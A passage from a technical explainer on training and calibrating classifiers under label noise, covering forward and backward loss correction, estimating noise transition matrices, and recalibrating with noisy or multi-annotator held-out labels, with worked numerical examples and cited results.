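At 60% noise, the most common label in an affected class is wrong. Minimising cross-entropy then favours the wrong class, so correction can change the predicted class as well as its confidence. Forward and backward correction have the same minimiser, so Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction is hampered by the matrix inversion or by a loss that is harder to optimise. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiments measured accuracy but not calibration.

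### What a wrong noise rate does

The matrix also allows a correction without retraining. One can train with ordinary cross-entropy, treat the output as g̃ and solve for g. For symmetric noise with an assumed rate ω′, this direct inversion gives

g(k) = (g̃(k) − ω′/(K − 1)) / (1 − ω′K/(K − 1))

If the assumed rate is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the cat gets 0.60, the dog 0.27 and each of the other classes 0.017. These are valid probabilities, so forward correction has the same minimiser, and the network stays underconfident by 10 points.

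If the assumed rate is 0.5, direct inversion gives the cat 0.85, the dog 0.35 and each of the other eight classes −0.025. Forward correction cannot produce negative probabilities because f comes from a softmax. Its best output gives the cat 0.72, the dog 0.28 and the other eight classes zero. Backward correction with cross-entropy has no minimum here, but with the squared loss it gives the cat 0.75.

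The good result of forward correction at 0.5 depends on the eight impossible classes, as the last column of this table shows:

| Assumed noise rate | Blurred photograph | Clear photograph of a cat | Cat 70%, other nine classes equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

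In the last column, every class remains possible after the inversion, so nothing limits the overcorrection and the network becomes overconfident by 15 points. If the assumed noise rate is too low, the network remains underconfident in all three cases. If it is too high, it does little harm when most classes are clearly impossible, but more when the uncertainty is spread over many classes.

### Why noisy labels alone do not reveal the noise

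Assumed noise rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.4 explain the labels of the blurred photograph equally well. Each comes with a different clean posterior, but all three predict the label "cat" 43.3% of the time and "dog" 21.1% of the time, so log loss on noisy held-out labels cannot identify the right rate. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that, in general, if the transition matrix and the clean posterior are both unknown, several pairs can produce the same noisy posterior, and estimating both requires a further assumption. If the matrix is known, the clean posterior is identifiable.

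Noisy labels can still show that an assumed noise rate is too high, but not that it is too low. If the noise were symmetric with a rate of 0.5, every label would appear at least 5.6% of the time for every input. Eight of the labels appear only 4.4% of the time for the blurred photograph, which rules out that rate.

### Ways to estimate the matrix

An anchor point is an input that belongs to one class with certainty. Its noisy posterior is that class's row of the noise matrix. For a clear photograph of a cat, the probabilities are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.044 for each other label. Patrini and colleagues first train a network with the uncorrected loss. For each class, they find the input with the highest predicted probability of that label and copy the network's output for it into the matrix. In most experiments, they use the input at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead of the maximum.

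The method can overestimate or underestimate the noise. If the clearest cat photographs are only 90% likely to show a cat and otherwise show a dog, the network's best possible output for "cat" is 0.544, and the estimated noise rate is 46% instead of 40%. If the network has memorised its labels and outputs 0.95, the estimate is 5% and the correction has almost no effect. The first network must therefore be well calibrated for the recorded labels. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, the estimate was so poor that forward correction did worse than no correction.

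De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use groups of examples instead of reading probabilities from single inputs. For each class, they train a binary classifier to select a group in which that label is as common as possible, subject to a minimum group size. They then count the labels in the group, using data the classifier did not see in training. With a group of 250 examples, the estimated share of correct labels would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If 5% of the group belonged to other classes, the estimated noise rate in the running example would be 43%.

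The estimation error is provably at most a bias from such impurities plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the group size. In tests on handwritten digits and a dataset of letters, the error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. The method needs a separate classification problem for each class and may work poorly for rare classes.

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours. If neighbours share a true class, the noise can be estimated from how often their labels disagree. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, two such labels agree with probability 0.6² + 9 × 0.044² = 0.38. Neighbours from different classes would agree less often, which would make the noise estimate too high.

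The same idea explains how many noisy labels per example are needed to identify a matrix that varies between inputs. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three informative labels are enough and two are not, whereas most datasets have only one label per example.

A noise-adaptation layer is a linear layer added after the softmax to learn the noise matrix during training, instead of fixing it in advance. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) traces forward correction back to this design. The training loss alone does not determine the matrix, because the loss would be just as low if the layer remained an identity matrix and the rest of the network learned the noisy posterior. Patrini and colleagues report that learning the layer requires a penalty on its diagonal and a fixed update schedule. These choices add the assumption needed to settle on one matrix, but that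 assumption may be false.

The most direct way to estimate the noise is to have an expert check some of the training labels, called a trusted set, and count the errors. If the expert checks the labels of 100 images of cats and the noise rate is 40%, the standard error of the estimate is 5 points. An error of that size shifts the confidence for the blurred photograph by about 5 points. Symmetric noise has only one rate, so all classes can contribute to the estimate, and 1,000 checked labels reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. A general noise matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 free entries, so estimating it requires far more checked labels.

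When no trusted labels exist, *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) automatically selects a subset of examples that appear clean, trains a network on it and uses the network's probabilities in place of the true labels. The noise estimate depends on how clean the subset is and how well that network is calibrated.

Trusted labels may be more useful for training than for estimating the noise matrix. Patrini and colleagues used 50,000 trusted labels to estimate the matrix for Clothing1M. After training on the million noisy images, accuracy was 68.9% with cross-entropy and 69.8% with forward correction. The same kind of network reached 75.2% when trained only on the 50,000 images with trusted labels, and 80.4% when trained first on the noisy images with forward correction and then on the trusted ones.

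### Failure with the true matrix

Researchers long blamed the weak results of loss correction mainly on poor estimates of the matrix. Feng and colleagues tested this in March 2026 by giving forward correction the exact matrix. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell until it was no better than that of a network trained without correction.

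Their analysis compares complete memorisation with an ideal case, in which the network reaches the risk minimiser and forward correction has an ECE of zero. In that case, forward correction is more accurate than plain cross-entropy only on inputs where the noise changes the most probable label.

Feng and colleagues use this result to explain the early peak in accuracy, but it cannot explain a gain under symmetric noise, because such noise leaves the most probable label unchanged. Slower memorisation is a more likely reason. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.01 for "lorry", and the recorded label is "lorry". Cross-entropy pushes up the lorry logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.99. Forward correction instead uses the probability that the photograph shows a lorry, given the label and the network's prediction. With 40% noise this probability is 0.12, so the gradient's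 magnitude is only 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11.

The corrected loss still pushes the network towards the wrong label, though less strongly. A network that memorises its training data fits each example separately. If it assigns the photograph a probability of 1 of being a cat, the corrected loss for the label "lorry" is −ln 0.044 = 3.11. If it assigns a probability of 1 to lorry instead, the loss falls to −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The loss for a single label is always lowest when all the probability goes to the class most likely to produce that label. Under symmetric noise this is the recorded class, so the corrected network makes the same predictions as an uncorrected one, with a confidence of 1.

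Under other kinds of noise, memorisation can lead to stranger results. Feng and colleagues give an example with three classes:

| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Images of each class receive the correct label more often than any other single label. But birds are the class most likely to be labelled "dog", and dogs are the class most likely to be labelled "cat". A network that fully minimised the corrected loss on each example would therefore predict "bird" for images labelled "dog", "dog" for those labelled "cat", and never "cat". In practice, a network that fits the recorded labels first can get stuck there, because softmax gradients nearly vanish when any class has a probability close to 1.

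The researchers also prove that a noisy label never carries more information than a clean one about which clean posterior is right. In a related calculation with ten equally common and clearly distinguishable classes, a correct label carries 3.3 bits of information about the true class, while a label with 40% symmetric noise carries 1.1. The right matrix removes the bias from the training target but does not restore this information.

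### Getting closer to the ideal case

If memorisation causes correction to fail, correction should help when memorisation is limited. Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on a fixed, pretrained network, which has little capacity to memorise individual labels. Forward correction with the true matrix then improved accuracy, mostly at high noise rates, and improved ECE more consistently. This is the most direct evidence that correction can improve calibration in practice.

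Another experiment gave each CIFAR-10 image between one and ten noisy labels. It compared forward correction with an idealised form of sample selection that discards exactly the wrong labels. As the number of labels per image grew, forward correction approached the accuracy of selection, and its ECE was markedly lower.

They also tested two practical recipes that combine forward correction with self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. One recipe, FEC, keeps the pretrained features fixed, and the other, JEC, continues to train them. The table gives accuracies under symmetric noise:

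| Training | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.4% | 62.9% | 46.7% | 19.9% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 63.3% | 46.6% | 19.9% |
| Mixup | 87.1% | 71.6% | 57.3% | 30.8% |
| FEC | 87.3% | 85.6% | 58.6% | 52.7% |
| JEC | 88.8% | 78.5% | 64.9% | 50.1% |

At 50% noise, much of the gain also appears with Mixup alone. The comparison doesn't include a model that combines pretraining and Mixup without correction, so it doesn't show how much the matrix contributes. Fixed features can also suit the task poorly. On Clothing1M, FEC reached 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for cross-entropy and 72.2% for JEC. These results all measure accuracy. Mixup's effect on confidence needs a separate check because Mixup changes the training labels.

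Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* that the length of training matters. With the true matrix and 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction reached 68.4% after 200 epochs, 72.0% with early stopping, and 73.7% with early stopping and Mixup. They chose the stopping epoch using 1,000 clean images from a different noise setting.

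Their own method uses the calculation that gave the lorry a probability of 0.12. When the most probable class under this calculation differs from the recorded one, an extra loss term widens the gap between that class's logit and the next highest. The method scored 7.0 points higher than full-length forward correction in the same setting, and at least 2.5 points higher in four others. However, the extra term does not depend on the true class probabilities. For the blurred photograph, it could widen the gap between the cat and dog logits beyond the value that gives a probability of 0.70, so minimising the loss is no longer guaranteed to produce a calibrated classifier.

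### Noise that varies from input to input

A single matrix applies the same correction to every input, even when the noise rate varies. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the same confidence, 0.60, to dark photographs of cats, 40% of which had wrong labels, and to correctly labelled clear photographs, 60% of which showed cats. If the two sets are equally common, the average noise rate is 20%. Correcting with this rate gives a confidence of 0.74 for both, assuming that the other nine classes are equally likely for the clear photographs. This is 26 points too low for the dark photographs and 14 points too high for the clear ones.

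*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) presents a method in which the network learns how uncertain each input's label is. For each class, the network outputs a mean logit and a standard deviation, which define a normal distribution. The method draws many sets of logits from these distributions, divides them by a temperature, applies the softmax to each set and averages the results. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this average and the recorded label. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a later version in which the logits of different classes can vary together.

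Random variation in the logits lowers the model's average confidence. With two classes and a logit gap of 2, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. If the gap varies with a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 0.72. The model can therefore keep a large mean gap for an input with unreliable labels and still predict its class with less confidence, which reduces the pressure to fit each wrong label.

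But the average still predicts the recorded label, and cross-entropy drives it towards the noisy posterior. Collier and colleagues measured ECE against test labels with the same noise as the training labels. On CIFAR-10, where they corrupted 21% of the labels on average, their method had an ECE of 4.2 points, or 2.2 after temperature scaling. Its accuracy on the true labels was 85.9%, but predictions that accurate match such noisy labels only about 70% of the time. A mean confidence near 70% therefore looks well calibrated in this test, although it is about 16 points too low for the true labels.

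Methods that come closer to the clean posterior score worse on the same test. A network with 86% accuracy and perfect calibration for the true labels would have an ECE of about 16 points on the noisy ones. MentorNet and Co-teaching, which try to filter out wrong labels, had ECEs of 14.4 and 22.0 points. These figures do not show that their confidences are worse calibrated for the true labels.

The noise in this experiment also depended only on the class, with rates from 0 to 60%, so the experiment did not test whether the model can recognise individual unreliable inputs. An accuracy gain from 45.9% to 46.8% on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes and naturally occurring label errors, is better evidence of the model's practical value.

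*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) applies the approach to data about the Earth's surface, using the learned variance both to detect inputs with noisy labels and to express the uncertainty of predictions. With only one label per input, however, the variance cannot distinguish a labelling error from an ambiguous image, so nothing in training leads the model to treat the dark and clear photographs differently.

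### When correction is worth its assumptions

If only accuracy matters, correction is often unnecessary. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove that training as if the labels were correct is nearly the best strategy in the worst case, when nothing more is known about the noise. They also achieved the best accuracy on a benchmark of human labelling errors by training a linear classifier on self-supervised features without correction. Their theoretical result requires the most probable label to be correct for most inputs. When the noise makes a wrong label the most common one, as in the experiments with 60% class-dependent noise, correction with a known noise matrix can recover accuracy that ordinary training loses.

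An alternative way to calibrate the classifier is to train it with cross-entropy and then fit a temperature on clean labels. Both methods give the blurred photograph a confidence of 0.70. If users need only the top class's confidence, temperature scaling is simpler and needs no noise model. Loss correction has an advantage when the other probabilities matter, because it also restores the dog's 0.30. It also has an advantage when noise rates differ between classes, because a single temperature cannot correct for that.

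Correction is most useful when checked labels support the estimated noise matrix, the noise depends mainly on the class, and pretrained features or early stopping keep the network from memorising the training labels. Forward correction is the better default because its probabilities stay valid and its loss has a lower bound. Training one network with forward correction at the lowest plausible noise rates and another at the highest shows how much the confidences depend on the estimate. If the two networks differ by more than is acceptable for the application, checking more labels will help more than choosing a different loss.

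## Measuring and recalibrating when the held-out labels are noisy too

Suppose a ten-class classifier is right 90% of the time, but symmetric noise has replaced 20% of the labels in its test set. The measured accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2/9 = 0.722, where the second term counts the few wrong predictions that match a wrong label. If the classifier's confidence is 0.72 on every prediction, it looks calibrated but is underconfident by 18 points, while the correct confidence of 0.90 would make it look overconfident by the same amount.

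The first case is more likely in practice. Training with cross-entropy on labels with 20% noise pulls a network's confidence towards the rate at which its predictions match such noisy labels, which is 0.72 here. The resulting calibration error doesn't show up when the test labels come from the same source as the training labels.

### How the bias arises and why more data leaves it in place

Anyone who knows the noise rate can reverse the calculation. If ã is the measured accuracy, the true accuracy is

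a = (ã − ω/(K − 1)) / (1 − ωK/(K − 1))

In the example, this is (0.722 − 0.022)/0.778 = 0.90.

A larger test set does not help, because it reduces only the error due to chance. The standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.4 points with 1,000 test labels and 0.14 points with 100,000, but both measurements are centred on 72.2% rather than on the true accuracy.

The bias, ω(Ka − 1)/(K − 1), grows with a bin's accuracy. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence, now assuming ten classes and 20% symmetric noise in the test labels. It leaves out chance variation.

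| Confidence | Predictions | True accuracy | Match with recorded labels | Apparent gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.72 | +0.23 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

The true ECE is 5 points, the true signed gap is +1, and two of the three groups are underconfident. Measured against the noisy labels, the ECE is 17 points and the signed gap is +17, which looks like uniform overconfidence that a single temperature could fix.

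Noisy test labels can therefore make the loss with worse calibration look better. With 40% noise, a confidence of 0.43 for the blurred photograph would look perfectly calibrated, while the correct confidence of 0.70 would look overconfident by 27 percentage points.

### Temperature scaling towards the wrong target

Ordinary temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy on the held-out labels, so it brings confidence as close as it can to the accuracy measured against those labels. If a network has the correct confidence of 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10 equally among nine other classes, 20% noise in the held-out labels leads to a fitted temperature of 1.39, which wrongly lowers the confidence to 0.72. If training has already brought the confidence to 0.72, the fitted temperature is 1 and the error remains. The noisy runs of Laya by Khan and Misri combine the two effects.

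Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2018) reported this sensitivity early, in *Attended Temperature Scaling*. They randomly replaced 10% to 50% of the validation labels for four combinations of network and dataset, and found that temperature scaling missed the best temperature even at low noise rates. Their alternative builds a pool for each class from the examples with that label and those for which the network gives the class a probability above a threshold, so a mislabelled cat can still enter the cat pool. In their tests, the method was more robust to noise than temperature scaling unless the labels were badly corrupted. However, they chose the threshold using the same noisy labels, and the method does not use the noise rate.

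As with the training losses, predictions and one label per input are not enough to tell wrong labels from difficult inputs. Correcting for the noise requires more information, such as the noise rate or repeated labels, or an assumption about which labels to trust.

### Correcting the accuracy in each bin

Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System*, use the noise rate. Confidence does not depend on the test labels, so only the accuracy in each bin needs correcting. For symmetric noise, the procedure is as follows:

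1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence and divide them into bins of equal size. The experiments used 15.
2. In each bin, compute the share of predictions that match the recorded label.
3. Apply the inverse formula to this share. Replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.
4. Choose the temperature that minimises the average absolute difference between the bins' corrected accuracies and their mean confidences.

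The method requires only the number of wrong labels in a bin, not which ones are wrong. The noise rate predicts this number well if the bin is large.

For class-dependent noise, we find the fraction of examples in the bin with each pair of predicted class and recorded label, then multiply this table by the inverse of the noise matrix. The diagonal entries of the result estimate how often each class is both predicted and true, and their sum is the corrected accuracy.

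The correction makes the estimate less precise. For the 600 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.2 points with clean labels. With noisy labels, it is 1.8 points before the correction and 2.4 after, because the formula divides by 0.778. Matching the precision of clean labels would take 3.7 times as many noisy ones.

The method also assumes that, once the true class is fixed, labelling errors are unrelated to the network's prediction and confidence. Suppose half of the test photographs are clear and correctly labelled, while the other half are dark and have 40% of their labels wrong. The network is right on 95% of the clear photographs and 85% of the dark ones, and it is more confident on the clear ones. Correcting both halves with the average noise rate of 20% gives an accuracy of 119% for the clear photographs, which the procedure cuts to 100%, and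 64% for the dark ones. The correction therefore widens the gap from 10 points to 36. Corrected accuracies well above 100% in large bins suggest that the assumed noise rate is too high for those bins.

### Results on medical images

Penso gives detailed results for networks trained on clean labels, with 20% wrong labels in the validation set and clean labels in the test set. The table shows the ECE of a 50-layer network with 15 equal-count bins, averaged over three runs:

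| Dataset | No scaling | Scaling on clean labels | Ordinary scaling on noisy labels | Corrected scaling on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 4.6 points | 1.6 points | 11.8 points | 1.5 points |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 3.5 points | 2.0 points | 18.8 points | 3.0 points |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 11.5 points | 2.2 points | 13.0 points | 2.4 points |

Ordinary scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling on all three datasets. The bias formula, applied to the networks' accuracies, predicts underconfidence of 13, 18 and 17 points after ordinary scaling, and the measured error is close to the prediction on the first two datasets. The fitted temperature rose steadily as Penso increased the noise rate from 0 to 40%, because the wrong labels made the network look more overconfident.

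The corrected method did almost as well as scaling on clean labels. It fell slightly short on HAM10000, which has only 1,001 validation images, or about 67 per bin, so the corrected accuracy of a typical bin has a standard error of about 7 points. Cutting values above 100% also makes the averages for the most accurate bins slightly too low, because it removes only upward errors.

These tests assume a known noise rate. In a second set of experiments, both the training and the validation labels were noisy, and Penso took the noise matrix from a noise-adaptation layer learned during training. *A Joint Training and Confidence Calibration Procedure* (2024) describes the same combination. The table compares the results with those for the true matrix:

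| Dataset and noise rate | No scaling | Ordinary scaling | Corrected, true matrix | Corrected, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, balanced classes, 20% | 21.3 points | 10.5 points | 3.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Chest X-rays, all images, 5% | 18.7 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 points | 12.8 points |
| Chest X-rays, all images, 20% | 18.2 points | 12.0 points | 4.6 points | 7.3 points |
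| Skin lesions, 20% | 4.8 points | 19.1 points | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Colon tissue, 20% | 3.4 points | 12.3 points | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

The method's main weakness is its estimate of the noise. More than 60% of the images in the full chest X-ray dataset belong to the class "no finding", and Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate a noise matrix from such unbalanced classes. At 5% noise, using the poor estimate was worse than ignoring the noise. On the skin lesions, the corrected method with the estimated matrix was much better than ordinary scaling but worse than not recalibrating the network.

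Small errors in the assumed noise rate have a limited effect. In the opening example, assuming a rate of 15% instead of 20% lowers the estimated accuracy from 90% to 85%, and assuming 25% raises it to 96%. When Penso varied the assumed rate on the colon images, the corrected method clearly outperformed ordinary scaling over a wide range around the true rate.

### Correcting the labels of several annotators

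If several people have labelled each example, their answers can replace a separate estimate of the noise rate. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, develop such a method for two classes, which they code as 0 and 1. Let a be the probability that an annotator answers 1 when the truth is 0, and b the probability that the annotator answers 1 when the truth is 1. If A is the annotator's answer, the corrected label is

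(A − a)/(b − a)

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. An answer of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and an answer of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Neither number is a probability, but the corrected answers equal the true label on average. When the truth is 1, the average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and when the truth is 0, it is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The noise-corrected ECE averages these numbers in each bin in place of the labels and compares the result with the mean predicted probability of class 1. With several annotators, it uses a weighted average of their corrected labels, which can give the most reliable annotators the most weight.

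Majority voting reduces the bias but generally does not remove it. If 90% of a group of examples truly belong to class 1, a single annotator with these error rates would label 73% of the group as class 1. A majority vote of three such annotators, with independent errors, would raise that to 81%. Labelling more examples would not change the 81%, but adding more annotators per example would bring it closer to 90%.

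The error rates a and b are usually unknown, but they can be estimated from repeated labels. If annotators work independently, they agree more often than chance would produce only because both respond to the true class, so the excess agreement measures how accurate they are. With three or more annotators, their answers alone determine the rates. With two, one also needs two groups of examples with different shares of class 1, such as those with low and high predicted probabilities. In each group, one counts how often each annotator answers 1 and how often both do. These six frequencies determine the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the true share of class 1 in each group.

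The method relies on these assumptions:

- **Stable error rates.** An annotator's error rates depend on the true class but not on the predicted probability. The correction needs this even when the rates are known.
- **Independent errors.** Given the true class and the predicted probability, one annotator's error does not make another's more likely. Only the estimation of the rates needs this. If annotators misread the same blurred images, they agree too often, look more accurate than they are, and the correction comes out too small.
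- **Informative answers.** Each annotator's answers must depend on the true class, and at least one annotator must be known to answer 1 more often when the truth is 1. Otherwise, swapping the two classes would explain the answers equally well.

### Three sources of error

Hanada and Futami prove a limit on the error of their estimate that has three parts:

|estimated ECE − true ECE| ≤ L × h + B × √(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η))/n) + d

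The first part is the binning error, which depends on the width h of the widest bin and on L, which measures how quickly the calibration error changes with the predicted probability. The middle part is the sampling error for n examples and M bins, and the limit holds with probability 1 − η. B is the average of 1/(b − a) over the annotators, so unreliable annotators increase the sampling error. The last part, d, comes from errors in the estimated rates a and b.

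With ten bins, 10,000 examples and b − a = 0.7, the sampling part is 6.6 points at 95% probability. If an annotator is wrong 30% of the time for both classes, b − a is 0.4, and the same limit needs about three times as many examples. More evaluation examples reduce only the sampling part, while more repeated labels reduce errors in the rates, provided the assumptions hold.

The limit is conservative. In simulations with 8,000 examples, three annotators and estimated rates, the average error was about 0.4 points for two miscalibrated predictors. It was about 1.3 points for a perfectly calibrated predictor, where chance can only raise the ECE. Using all the examples both to estimate the rates and to compute the ECE gave smaller errors than splitting them between the two tasks.

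### Recalibration with corrected labels

The same corrected labels can be used to recalibrate the probabilities. For temperature scaling, Hanada and Futami replace the recorded labels in the cross-entropy with the corrected ones, which is backward correction applied after training. They restrict the range of the temperature so that the corrected loss cannot decrease without limit.

They tested this on four tabular datasets, training six kinds of classifiers on the original labels and then simulating two to four annotators with error rates between 2% and 30%. The table shows the ECE on the original test labels, averaged over classifiers and noise settings. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. The binning method replaces each probability with the average label in its bin.

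| Dataset | Before | Temperature, uncorrected | Temperature, corrected | Platt, corrected | Bins, uncorrected | Bins, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

On ACSIncome, ordinary temperature scaling on the annotators' average answers nearly doubled the ECE, while the corrected version more than halved it. On MEPS, even corrected temperature scaling made calibration worse. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a log loss close to the best that any temperature can achieve, but not a lower ECE. A likely reason is that, with two classes, a temperature can only move all the probabilities towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. If the probabilities for class 1 are too high on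 average, temperature scaling cannot lower them all, whereas Platt scaling can.

A simulation with 12,000 examples, a third of them used for recalibration, separates this limitation from the effect of noise. The ECE was 11.4 points before recalibration. Temperature scaling reduced it to 6.6 points with either clean or corrected labels, so the remaining error came from the method, not the noise. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.6 points with clean labels and 1.0 with corrected labels. The corrected bins reached 1.6 points but had a higher log loss than corrected Platt scaling (0.369 against 0.357), partly because they give every example in a bin the same probability.

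### Better agreement with annotators, worse calibration

In all these experiments, the simulated annotators met the assumptions. CIFAR-10N is a harder test, with labels from three workers for each image. Hanada and Futami grouped the ten classes into animals and vehicles, and took the probability of "animal" from CLIP, a network that matches images to text descriptions. They estimated the workers' error rates from the answers alone and used the original CIFAR-10 labels only as a reference for the final check.

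| Recalibration | ECE against reference labels | ECE against workers' average answers | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 points | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Bins, uncorrected | 4.4 points | 0.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Bins, corrected | 0.5 points | 4.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Temperature, uncorrected | 5.8 points | 2.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Temperature, corrected | 0.6 points | 4.7 points | 0.4 points |

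Uncorrected bins brought the probabilities close to the workers' answers but doubled the ECE against the reference labels. Checking the result against other answers from the same workers would have led to choosing the uncorrected version, even though the corrected one was better. The noise-corrected ECE ranked the methods nearly correctly without any reference labels, so the correction belongs in both evaluation and recalibration.

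The result covers one network and an easy question, and all five repetitions used the same test images. Workers who confuse an animal with a vehicle have probably made a careless mistake, and careless mistakes are more likely to be independent than errors on hard images. The evidence for the method is therefore weaker for tasks where annotators tend to make the same mistakes, such as reading difficult scans.

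### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents LWCal, a method for two-class tabular data that requires neither a noise rate nor repeated labels. LWCal computes the cross-entropy loss of each held-out example from its recorded label and the classifier's probability. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.5, and the weight falls towards a minimum of 0.05 as the loss rises. LWCal then uses these weights to fit an isotonic regression, a step function that never decreases, which maps the original probabilities to new ones.

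A second version, Gated-LWCal, measures the share of held-out labels that differ from the classifier's predicted class. Above 29%, it starts mixing the original probabilities back in, and from 41% it uses only the original ones.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on nine small datasets, six from the scikit-learn library and three artificial ones. Training and calibration labels were noisy and test labels were clean. The table averages over symmetric noise and noise that affects one class more, with random forests as the classifiers:

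| Noise rate | ECE, original | ECE, ordinary isotonic | ECE, LWCal | Log loss, original | Log loss, LWCal | Log loss, Gated-LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8 points | 8.5 points | 5.3 points | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 19.7 points | 15.1 points | 7.4 points | 0.381 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 30% | 21.2 points | 18.8 points | 12.7 points | 0.479 | 0.432 | 0.442 |
| 40% | 18.5 points | 16.6 points | 19.8 points | 0.594 | 0.700 | 0.640 |

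LWCal clearly helped up to 30% noise but made both measures worse at 40%. It also did better under symmetric noise, where its average ECE was 8.0 points, compared with 19.1 for the original probabilities. Under the unequal noise its ECE was 14.6 points, and its log loss was higher than that of the original probabilities. Isotonic regression on clean calibration labels had an average ECE of 5.7 points across all the noisy runs, half that of LWCal, so clean labels would still have helped.

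The method assumes that a label which contradicts a confident classifier is probably wrong, but this is false for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a classifier gives 100 examples a 0.7 probability of having the label 1, and 70 of them correctly have that label. If the 70 matching labels have a weight of 0.5 and the other 30 have a weight of 0.2, the weighted average is 35/41 = 0.85. LWCal would then make perfectly calibrated probabilities overconfident by 15 points. The problem appeared in the tests, where LWCal raised the ECE from 14.6 to 16.6 points on an artificial dataset with many weakly informative inputs.

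### How many clean labels a check needs

A small set of checked labels is the best option, because it requires no model of the noise. The signed gap is the first thing to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level, one needs roughly

n = 8 × a(1 − a)/d²

labels, where a is the accuracy.

| Gap to detect | Accuracy of 90% | Accuracy of 70% |
|---|---|---|
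| 10 points | about 70 labels | about 170 labels |
| 5 points | about 290 labels | about 670 labels |
| 2 points | about 1,800 labels | about 4,200 labels |

A few hundred labels are thus enough to detect the calibration errors of 10 to 30 points that heavy label noise typically causes, but not to decide between two losses whose calibration differs by a point or two.

Estimating ECE takes more labels than estimating the signed gap. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated the ECE that a perfectly calibrated version of Laya could reach by chance. The 95th percentile was about 5 points for a group of 681 examples and 20 points for a group of 25. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, the average ECE of random subsets fell from 26.3 points with 50 examples to 24.0 with 500, and its standard deviation fell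 from 3.8 to 0.8. The 0.8 understates how much ECE would vary across new samples of 500, because the subsets were drawn from only 771 examples and overlapped heavily.

Fitting a temperature takes few labels. Khan and Misri fitted a separate temperature for each type of question, and ten labelled examples per type were enough to reduce the average ECE over types from 14.3 to 8.9 points. Using all the available examples reduced it only to about 7.8. Platt scaling needed about 20 examples per type to do comparably well, binning about 40 and isotonic regression about 80. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 7.3 to 17.3 points, because the model was overconfident on one type and underconfident on another. Clean labels should therefore cover every group that may need a different correction, and the final test needs a separate set of clean labels.

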